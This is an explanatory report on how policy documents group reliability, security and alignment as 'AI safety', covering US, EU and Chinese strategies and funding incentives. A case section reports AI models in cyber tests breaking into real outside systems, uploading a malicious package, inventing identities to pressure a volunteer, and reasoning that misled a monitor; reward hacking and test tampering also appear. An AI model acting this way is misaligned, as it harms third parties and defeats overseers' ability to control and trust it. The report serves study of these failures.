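# How Grouping Reliability, Security and Value Alignment as "AI Safety" Affected Funding and Policy

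## Three problems that share the name AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Governments, companies and universities use the term, along with near-synonyms such as "safe AI" and "trustworthy AI", for three problems with different causes. Reliability work deals with malfunctions, security work deals with attacks, and alignment work deals with systems that work well and are not under attack but pursue a goal nobody intended.

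Since about 2015, policy documents have often put reliability, security and value alignment under one heading, and this choice has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research field's boundaries influence who collaborates with whom, which researchers count as experts in political debate, and how the field sets priorities. These effects grow stronger once funding bodies, journals and university departments adopt the same boundaries.

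### What each problem involves

Reliability means that a system does what its specification requires under the conditions it will meet, with no attacker involved. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car whose perception must cope with a sudden downpour and a medical program that misclassifies an X-ray because of a flaw in the image. Most current AI systems learn their behavior from training data, so a large part of reliability is robustness, which means performing well when inputs differ from that data. The evidence for a fix is test results showing an error rate below a preset limit over a stated range of conditions. Safety engineers and test engineers do this work, much as they do for aircraft and medical devices.

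Security means protecting an AI system, its data and its surroundings against people who attack or misuse it. Lin and colleagues break a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use. An attacker might corrupt the training data, steal the model, or plant instructions in a text that the system will read. To show that a defense works, security engineers write a threat model (a description of the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge) and have testers play that attacker. If an attack fails, that is good evidence that the defense works against the kind of attacker in the threat model, but not against other kinds.

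Reliability and security need different tools, as Lin and colleagues show with a comparison from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob can recompute to detect accidental damage. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. One can extend the comparison to alignment by supposing that Alice wrote something other than what she meant. Her message would still pass both checks, because they only detect changes made after she wrote it.

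Alignment means making the goals a system pursues match what its developers or users intend; older policy documents call it "value alignment". In goal misspecification, the objective that developers give the system fails to capture what they wanted. A model that earns reward for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Evidence of a fix is much harder to define here than for the other two problems, and researchers have no agreed pass mark of the kind a test engineer can use. Good behavior during a test may not carry over to real use, and a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers therefore consider observed behavior insufficient, especially for systems that act more independently,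 and want to examine a model's internal computations as well. Most people who do this work are machine-learning researchers, but some are philosophers and theorists.

### One case with all three faults

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that versions of its model Claude had entered the computer systems of outside organizations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) covers four of these incidents, which occurred across seven test runs. Every run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve secret information.

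The engineering fault was in the test environment. Every prompt said the model had no internet access, but in every case a misconfiguration had left access open. This was a reliability failure, because the environment did not meet its specification and nobody had attacked it. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope. Anthropic later acknowledged, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration itself.

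The security problem came partly from weak defenses in the systems that the models entered. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the less than an hour it was there, and the model went on to enter a security company's database. According to Anthropic's first report on the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models used basic techniques and did not exploit complex vulnerabilities. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

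The alignment fault concerns what the models did once signs appeared that the systems were real. Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which it kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5, the worst case, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers restarted the run from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual outputs from the run without the preceding history were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system.

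Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

At first, in its July report, Anthropic had judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that surrounds a model during a test. A security practitioner, McKerchar, took a similar view the next day in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post on the website of the security company Sophos. He treated the disclosure as another version of the containment problem he had seen in an earlier incident at OpenAI, with established cybersecurity practice still deciding the outcome. By September Anthropic had withdrawn its first reading, saying it had put too much weight on what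 the model said it believed. Anthropic found the three original incidents within a day of starting its review, but the alignment diagnosis took almost seven weeks longer and needed experiments on the models. Even then, Anthropic described the evidence from the models' internal computations as weak. The diagnosis is also a company's assessment of its own products. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organization, for a separate investigation.

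Fixing any one of these faults would have left the others in place. A sealed network would have prevented these incidents, as Anthropic believes, but the model would still have had the same tendencies. A British test provides direct evidence of this. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own cyber exercise and deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the exercise, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious sequence, the model invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Faulty engineering also contributed, because in some runs a badly configured prompt made the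 task look impossible within the rules. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

Stronger defenses at the outside organizations might have kept the models out, but the network would still have been open and the models still ready to try elsewhere. In one incident, an internal research model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others. Anthropic later tested its own safeguards and found that the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products would have stopped the three main incidents. Evaluators routinely switch these filters off to measure a model's full abilities. An offline monitor that read the models' reasoning did much worse on Mythos 5, flagging only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the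 reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. An alignment fault can therefore disable a security control, and a security team that tested the monitor only against human attackers might never find out.

Finally, a better-aligned model would have stopped once it had good evidence that its target was real. But the misconfiguration would have remained for the next model, and a human criminal could have entered the outside systems just as easily. It is also unclear how to certify such a model. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are hard to interpret because the automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, and the newer models acted harmfully only when they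 correctly stated that the setting was a simulation.

The remedies also involved different kinds of work. For containment, Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, which is a yes-or-no check. For alignment, it is expanding a type of training that gives the model an impossible task and rewards it only for accepting that the task is impossible. It had prepared early examples for Mythos 5 but left them out of the final version, partly because of doubts about their quality and partly because employees found the alternative more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. A later experiment with more of this training lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to about 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. That is a real improvement, but another AI model did the grading, the scenarios were simulated, and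 nobody has established what score would be good enough.

### Where the categories overlap

The three problems are easier to separate in a definition than in a research budget. Goal misgeneralization is an alignment problem because the system pursues the wrong goal, but it appears only when conditions change, as robustness failures do. For example, a robot might learn to carry parcels to a reception desk in buildings where the desk is always next to the main entrance. In a building with the desk upstairs, it navigates skillfully to the entrance and leaves the parcels there. A test engineer would record a failure under new conditions. An alignment researcher would add that the robot had learned to seek the entrance all along, so better navigation would not fix the problem.

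Something similar may have happened with Mythos 5. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models have come to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That assumption was correct in training but false on the open internet, where the model also carried over its habit of treating harmful actions as acceptable in a simulation. Anthropic found no single root cause, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the alignment failure was partly a failure to generalize from training conditions to real ones.

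Adversarial robustness, meaning performance that holds when someone deliberately chooses inputs to cause failure, involves both reliability and security. Lin and colleagues list it under security because there is an attacker, and put robustness to natural changes under safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the same research as an effort to estimate and improve the reliability of a system's components. Both descriptions are reasonable, but an analyst will count the same adversarial robustness grant as security spending under the first and reliability spending under the second.

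### Two attempts at a definition

Lin and colleagues propose distinguishing AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intended. They define AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its ability to remain "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". One reason they give for using precise terms is that funding agencies and foundations could then direct resources to specific categories of risk.

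The distinction Lin and colleagues draw gives a funder only half of what it would need for that purpose. It separates accidents from attacks, but puts alignment and ordinary reliability together on the accident side. An agency that adopted it could report how much it spent on defending against adversaries, but its "safety" total could consist entirely of work on cameras in heavy rain. The 2026 incidents are also hard to classify by intent. No person meant to harm the companies whose systems Claude entered, so for the developer this was an unintended outcome and a matter of safety, but for the companies it was an intrusion that their defenses had to withstand whatever the intruder was. Lin and colleagues allow for failures that cross the boundary, such as a security breach that causes an accident, but in these incidents the accident and the breach were the same event.

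The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They say it should explain what unites the research that people already regard as central to the field, and that using it should help reduce harm. They compare three candidates. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to large-scale disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

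"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" argues for defining AI safety broadly, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It rejects two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field to catastrophic risks, would arbitrarily exclude much central research, including work on interpretability and adversarial robustness, that concerns present systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. The Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, would exclude theoretical questions that engineering methods are poorly suited to answer, such as whether intelligent agents in general have reasons to seek power. It would also let a company profess a commitment to safety while ignoring harms from autonomous systems that have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Under the broad definition, every project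 could be judged on how much harm it is likely to prevent, and bias and privacy research would compete on the same terms as research on catastrophic risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose out under such a broad heading. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, because a field organized around harm reduction will still put it first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it will not prevent more. Their reply depends on funders being able to compare the merits of very different projects. They also observe that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. A grant panel choosing between a measurable reduction in error rates and an uncertain attempt to find out what a model is really pursuing may prefer the measurable project without ever deciding that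 alignment matters less.

Did grouping reliability, security and alignment under one name shift money and regulatory attention toward reliability, which is easier to specify and test, and leave too little for alignment? Or did the shared name bring alignment money it would not otherwise have had, or even let alignment researchers take over the word "safety" from engineers?

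## How national strategies put the three under one heading

Researchers grouped the three problems before governments did. Two research agendas from 2015 and 2016 treated malfunctions and wrongly specified goals as related problems, and one also included attacks. The US government cited both in its first national plan for AI research. Later US plans, the European Union's ethics guidelines and China's governance documents kept the grouping but differed widely in how much space they gave alignment.

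### Two research agendas

The earlier agenda grew out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) proposed research to ensure that AI systems do what people want them to do, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. At the time, Daniel Dewey studied machine superintelligence at Oxford, and the physicist Max Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on AI risks.

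Russell and colleagues divide their computer science program into four parts. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity means ensuring that a system with those properties does not also behave in unwanted ways. They express the difference as two questions for an engineer, "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Security means preventing manipulation by unauthorized people, and control means keeping a system open to human correction once it is running.

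Alignment falls under validity because proving that a system meets its requirements does not establish that the requirements are right. A verification theorem states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behavior satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the theorem is true, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, as when a car meets road conditions that its designers had ruled out. This is a failure of robustness. The system can also do harm if ψ is wrong. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is required to collect as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and collect it again. Its designers should have required a clean floor. A proof cannot catch this mistake because it only checks the system's behavior against ψ, and nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" against which to check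 ψ itself.

The four parts therefore cut across the division into reliability, security and alignment. The agenda covers each part twice, once for systems engineers were already building and once for future systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

| Part | Near-term systems | Much more capable future systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving properties of self-driving cars and the software beneath them | Proving properties of systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
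| Validity | Finding requirements that describe good behavior in each application | Systems that learn human values, since nobody can write them all down |
| Security | Protection against cyberattacks | "Containers" for systems that might themselves behave badly |
| Control | Handing control between a vehicle and its driver | "Corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or changes to their goals |

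Russell and colleagues justified this pairing mainly by continuity. Methods that remove bugs from today's software would remove the same bugs from a much more capable system, and stronger guarantees for machine learning would help in both cases. They also compared long-term research to home insurance, which can be worth a modest premium even if the chance of a fire is not high. They rejected some people's description of the agenda as "anti-AI". Putting superintelligence next to self-driving cars may have helped them answer that charge, though they do not give this as a reason for the pairing.

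They did not expect near-term work to be enough. A system that rewrites itself would have to show that its successor can be trusted, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a formal system from doing this in the obvious way for a successor of similar strength. There was little research on whether a system's learned version of a human concept would still be right in radically new circumstances. These are problems for theorists, and a test engineer working on a car would have no reason to take them up.

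The other agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, appeared in June 2016. Its unifying idea is the accident, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that results from the poor design of a machine-learning system. It sorts accidents by the point in the design process at which something went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example.

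If designers choose the wrong objective for a cleaning robot, it may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no messes to clean (reward hacking). If the designers know the right objective but it is impractical to check it often, they face the problem of scalable oversight. For instance, the robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whose phone it has found. Even with the right objective, the learning process can go wrong. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

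This scheme counts it as an accident both when a robot makes a mistake in a factory and when a robot blinds itself to earn reward. Amodei and colleagues chose this framing deliberately. Public discussion of wrong objectives had concentrated on superintelligent agents, which they thought led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on with existing systems. They supported work on security, privacy and fairness, but considered security a different class of problem and left it outside their scope.

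The two halves of this agenda were at very different stages. Amodei and colleagues could review a sizable literature on exploration and distributional shift, but they found much less on wrong objectives and described their own treatment as exploratory. Their discussion of side effects shows the difficulty. Penalizing a robot for any change to its surroundings would also make it resist changes that people make. One could instead compare the result with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box. A third option is to penalize the robot's potential influence, using a measure from information theory, but that measure counts a button that cuts the power to a million homes as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

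Reliability work was already easier to specify and test than alignment work when researchers first grouped them together. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* described established methods for distributional shift, a reliability problem, but the ideas it listed for side effects, an alignment problem, were partly flawed. If money later went to reliability work, the shared heading and the state of the research are both possible causes.

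### The US research plan of 2016

In the summer of 2016, the Obama administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy held workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for comments. It received 161 responses (White House, 2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, published extracts from those that dealt with safety and long-term outcomes in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI chose the extracts and had an interest in the subject, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

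Several respondents asked for alignment research by name. Nick Bostrom, for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four topics that he considered ready for funding: scalable oversight, reward hacking, value learning (inferring what people want from what they do) and interruptibility (removing a system's incentive to resist human interference). Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers start work early on aligning systems with their users' values. Alex Kozak of X, Google's lab for experimental projects, endorsed the five problems of Amodei and colleagues as the right ones for "better and safer real-world products". Kozak's response is an early sign that the accident framing worked as intended, by giving a company a commercial reason to care about reward hacking.

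Andrew Critch of MIRI linked alignment to security. Security engineers spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, and Critch thought people who build very capable AI would need the same habit, because a powerful optimizer may find ways around its constraints that its designers never imagined. He thought machine-learning researchers didn't practice this habit enough.

Others wanted the government to focus on ordinary engineering. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, called for a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It said that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, and that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a misunderstanding of the technology.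 The Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked officials not to describe the subject in alarming terms when nobody could quantify the risk.

The administration's general report on AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, held that the dispute mattered little for policy. In a passage that MIRI reproduced, the report said the right policies in the near to medium term would be "almost exactly the same" whether or not long-term fears about superintelligent AI were justified. It said the best preparation was to address present security, privacy and safety risks while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

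This is the clearest official argument for a single heading, and it rests on two assumptions, either of which could be wrong on its own. The first is that work on present risks builds the skills that alignment will need. The second is that someone will fund the longer-term research, which the officials included as an addition to present work. An agency could work only on present risks and still believe it was preparing for long-term ones too. MIRI, an alignment organization, called the report "very promising" in 2016 and regarded a place under the common heading as a gain.

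In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. A task force of its subcommittee on networking and information technology (NITRD) wrote the plan. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The plan set priorities for such spending but did not set any agency's research agenda or allocate money. It is therefore evidence of which research topics officials thought belonged together, but only indirect evidence of what they funded.

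Reliability, security and alignment all fall under the plan's Strategy 4, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems". The strategy begins with four sources of difficulty:

- environments too complex to test exhaustively;
- behavior that emerges when a system keeps learning after deployment;
- goal misspecification;
- variation in how people interact with the system.

The footnote to this list cites a March 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems. The list thus placed goal misspecification among the ordinary hazards of autonomy.

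The 2016 plan then calls for more investment in safety and security, with a footnote citing both research agendas, an article on concerns about AI and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk. Five headings follow, each with one paragraph of main text: explainability, trust, verification and validation, attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The alignment paragraph is about 90 words, roughly as long as the one on explainability. A box on NASA software that predicts equipment failures gives reliability some extra space. Judged by its headings, the plan gives alignment the same standing as security.

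The content of the paragraph is more limiting than its length. It concerns systems that may "eventually" improve themselves by rewriting their own software, and it asks for four things:

- monitoring of whether behavior stays consistent with the designers' original goals;
- confinement of systems during evaluation;
- value learning;
- value frameworks that provably survive self-modification.

This closely follows the long-term half of the agenda by Russell and colleagues. Of Bostrom's four topics, only value learning appears by name.

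The plan therefore has no research program for goal misspecification in ordinary systems. NITRD names it as a present difficulty, but the only paragraph on alignment deals with hypothetical self-modifying machines. The topic would have fit naturally under validation, which the plan defines as establishing that a system meets the user's operational needs, much as Russell and colleagues had defined validity. But the paragraph on verification and validation goes on to discuss how to detect, diagnose and repair malfunctions. Those methods would not help with a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again, because it is not malfunctioning.

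Strategy 4 treats human control similarly. Its paragraph on trust lists the ability to recover control among the features of trusted systems, with manual vehicle controls as the example. Bostrom's response and the agenda by Russell and colleagues both emphasized a harder question, whether a capable system might act to stop people from recovering control, but Strategy 4 does not mention it.

The plan's summary narrows the subject further, describing the aim of Strategy 4 as systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy" without mentioning goals or values. An official who read only the summary would have understood Strategy 4 as a program for reliability and security.

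### The updates of 2019 and 2023

Before the first revision, the government asked for comments again. AAAI (2018) repeated its call for a discipline of AI safety engineering, in almost the same words as two years earlier, and its view of loss of control. It also said that AI systems must act on values aligned with those of users and society, and that nobody yet knew how to build this in. But it discussed this as a matter of ethical decision-making under human-AI collaboration, not under safety.

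The 2019 update kept all of the 2016 text on Strategy 4, including the alignment paragraph, and added five paragraphs. The additions begin with attacks that use inputs to make a system do the wrong thing, corrupt data so that it learns the wrong thing, or use queries to make it reveal private information. They then cover safety throughout a system's life, how larger systems inherit the weaknesses of their AI components, and formal methods for showing that a system does what its specification requires "and no more". One sentence recommends borrowing from safety engineering for other autonomous systems, in terms close to AAAI's. Officials may have taken the idea from AAAI's response, but they did not adopt its conclusion. In the next sentence, they explain that AI also needs new techniques of its own.

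None of the new paragraphs is about alignment. The closest they come is a call for methods of "containment" and for safety objectives that reflect the designers' goals. A sidebar lists what agencies had started since 2016. The Transportation Department had issued guidance on automated vehicles. IARPA and DARPA, which fund research for the intelligence agencies and the military, had announced three programs on attacks against AI systems. The Defense Department had committed itself to leading in "military ethics and AI safety". The list is a better guide to what agencies were doing than the plan's priorities, and it includes no program specifically on alignment. The 2016 plan had given alignment its own heading, but the officials who compiled the update three years later either found nothing to list under it or did not look.

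The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) rewrote the strategy, dropping the five headings and the list of four difficulties. Goal misspecification disappeared with the list. The strategy now has two headings, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI", with four paragraphs under each. The paragraphs in all three editions, counted by main subject, are as follows.

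| Text of Strategy 4 | Reliability | Security | General or mixed | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paragraphs added in 2019 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 update | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The count leaves out introductions, lists and sidebars, and some of the assignments are debatable. The paragraph on trust, for example, counts as reliability because it covers the need for accurate and reliable systems, but it also covers user interfaces. On any reasonable count, alignment has one paragraph in every edition. That is one of five in 2016, one of ten in 2019 with the old text included, and one of eight in 2023. Security's share grew most, from a fifth of the paragraphs to half. Any space alignment lost in these plans went at least as much to security as to reliability. The introduction to the 2023 strategy does emphasize reliability more, since it presents how much testing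 is enough before deployment as the fundamental question.

The only paragraph on alignment in the 2023 text also covers more than its predecessor. It mentions existential risk from artificial general intelligence, which the 2016 text on Strategy 4 did not, and adds the danger that society will come to depend on AI in unpredictable ways. It then describes specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task. The White House listed all of these as long-term risks that are hard to quantify and need more research.

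Calling specification gaming a long-term risk was a step backwards, because it meant agencies could no longer be expected to work on it immediately. Specification gaming is the same fault as reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had presented seven years earlier as a problem ready for experiments.

Two other parts of the 2023 text show how loosely the terms were used by then. "Securing AI" lists "metrics for goal alignment", without explanation, among open questions about AI security such as adversarial attacks. Strategy 3, on ethics and law, calls for research on "values-aligned" systems. The values there are privacy, accessibility, accountability and fairness, and the research concerns how to design for several of them together. This is a legitimate use of the words, but it is a different problem from whether a system pursues the goal its developers gave it. By 2023, alignment language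 appeared under safety, security and ethics, and no single section was assigned the problem.

Public comments seem to have had little to do with these changes. The Executive Office of the President (2023) reported more than 60 responses in the update's introduction, most of which touched on ethics or on safety and security. Many endorsed the existing structure, and the software industry group BSA recommended no major changes in direction. Researchers associated with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked for resources to go to societal issues such as equity in their *Response to Request for Information* (2022).

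The *RFI Response* (2022) from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, came closest to challenging the grouping. The institute pointed out that some safety methods may continue to work as AI advances while others will need adapting for more capable systems, so it wanted a forward-looking research program. This position is more cautious than the 2016 claim that both kinds of risk call for almost the same policies. The institute also objected that the plan referred to value alignment without specifying whose values. A system that serves one person needs a different design from one that serves society. Even so, the institute supported keeping all eight 2019 strategies and did not ask for alignment to have its own heading or budget.

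The next administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 grouped the work differently again, placing interpretability and control together with robustness.

### The European Union's guidelines

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission used a similar grouping in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the guidelines' seven requirements for AI systems, "technical robustness and safety", covers resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility.

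One of these four parts is security and the others are mostly reliability. A fallback plan, for example, might make a system switch from statistical methods to fixed rules when something goes wrong, or ask a human operator before it continues. The general description of the requirement could cover alignment, because it requires systems to reliably behave as intended. But the four parts that spell it out deal with attacks, breakdowns, wrong predictions and irreproducible results. A system that accurately and repeatably optimizes a badly chosen objective could satisfy all of them.

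Some of what alignment researchers care about appears elsewhere in the guidelines. A separate requirement on human agency and oversight covers people's ability to supervise a system and override its decisions. A short passage near the end on possible longer-term concerns recommends regular reassessment because the potential impact is high. Its footnote mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and says many people consider them unrealistic.

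The European group therefore separated human control from technical safety, which the Americans had kept together. In principle, this keeps human control from competing with accuracy testing. But it also leaves little about goals in the technical requirement, which engineers and testers would naturally take up. The preamble to the EU AI Act of 2024 still refers to the seven requirements.

### China and the word *anquan*

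Chinese joins two of the three problems in one word. *Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so "AI safety" and "AI security" usually have the same translation. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same", 2026), Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University's school of cyber science and engineering argues that Chinese engineers understand the difference but have no easy, lasting way to record it. Zhao says they have to explain it each time, and it gets lost in titles, indexes, requirement documents and review checklists.

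Zhao's main example is a self-driving car. Its makers argue that the car is safe because they have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. An attacker could defeat that argument by bypassing the signature check on software updates and installing code that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, a reviewer may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never request a threat model or evidence about the signature check. Zhao does not report a case in which this happened, so the example does not show how likely it is.

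Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, but this need not hide alignment, because the language has other words for it. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017 called for AI development that is safe, reliable and controllable. The section on supervision, however, is about keeping the development of the technology controllable. Officials were to watch AI's effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, study its consequences for national security, strengthen the cybersecurity of AI products, develop tests, and promote *anquan* certification. This is a program for state control of an industry, and it contains much less about whether a machine might escape its operators' control.

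In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, such as unreliable output, poisoned data and adversarial attacks, from risks that arise in its use. The risks of use include a future in which AI systems escape human control by acquiring outside resources, copying themselves, becoming self-aware, seeking power and competing with people for control. The September 2025 revision added a guiding principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

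Loss of control became more prominent in Chinese policy through documents from a cybersecurity committee, even though the same word still covered both safety and security. US officials had two separate words and defined both in the 2023 update, but alignment still had only one paragraph. Vocabulary alone does not explain how much attention a government gives to the problem. The 2024 Chinese text listed loss of control among the ethical risks, beside discrimination and disruption of the social order, but listing a risk does not commit anyone to fund research on it.

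Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word that already describes the protection of people and institutions, for security. He would leave the names of existing laws and standards unchanged and have new papers, textbooks and project documents give the official term and the new one side by side. He expects objections that the old usage is too well established and that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term. He answers that "firewall" and "sandbox" also came from outside computing, and that people will drop the new word if it proves useless.

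If Chinese engineers adopted the proposal, it would separate security from reliability but would not separate alignment from reliability. Zhao defines safety in terms of hazards, failures, performance limits and foreseeable misuse, and his glossary has no entry for alignment. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal would still fall under *anquan*, along with brake failures and sensor errors. The English distinction between safety and security that Lin and colleagues recommend has the same limitation.

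## How a shared heading can redirect money, and what would show that it did

Grouping reliability, security and alignment under one heading took money from alignment only if alignment received less than it would have under a heading of its own. A small share for alignment does not prove this, because alignment might have received the same amount or less on its own. The heading could have reduced alignment's funding without anyone intending it, by changing how researchers spend their time or which proposals pass review.

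### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents economists' standard model of jobs in which only some of the work can be measured. It introduces the model with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, so they preferred a fixed salary. The model gives conditions under which they are right.

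The model also fits a researcher who can either lower a vision system's error rate, which the funder can measure, or investigate what goal a system has learned, which the funder can't measure. In the simplest version, the researcher cares how many hours she works in total but not how she divides them. Suppose she is happy to work 40 hours a week. If she earns a fixed salary, the funder can ask for 20 hours on each task and get them. If the funder then adds a bonus for lower error rates, an hour on reliability earns her more than an hour on alignment, so she moves all 40 hours to reliability and may work a few more. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, because its size only changes how many extra hours she works.

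Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract of this kind is a fixed wage with no bonus. Their example is a builder remodeling a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but can't easily measure the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or advice. A bonus for finishing on time would draw the builder's effort away from these.

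Most people are not indifferent between tasks, and many alignment researchers chose the subject because they care about it. A more general version of the model allows for this. It assumes that the researcher does some of both tasks and that the funder can measure only task 1. The best payment per unit of measured work is then:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the funder of a little more work on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the researcher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra hour of measured work. The denominator reduces the payment when the measurement is noisy (σ₁²) and the researcher dislikes risk (r).

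Suppose an extra hour on either task is worth $100 to the funder, each extra hour on reliability takes half an hour away from alignment, and reliability is measured exactly. The funder gains $100 and loses $50, so the best bonus for reliability is $50 an hour. If an hour of alignment is worth $200, the gain and loss cancel out, and the best bonus is zero even with perfect measurement. At $300, the formula gives a bonus of minus $50. The funder could hardly charge researchers for good results, since the researchers could hide them, so in practice it would again pay no bonus.

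The effect weakens or disappears under several conditions:

- **The tasks help each other.** If work on reliability makes alignment work easier to do, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for reliability increases both. It is not enough for reliability results to make alignment results more valuable, because only the researcher's costs determine how much alignment work the bonus brings about.
- **The tasks are independent.** If C₁₂ is zero, the funder can reward reliability without affecting alignment.
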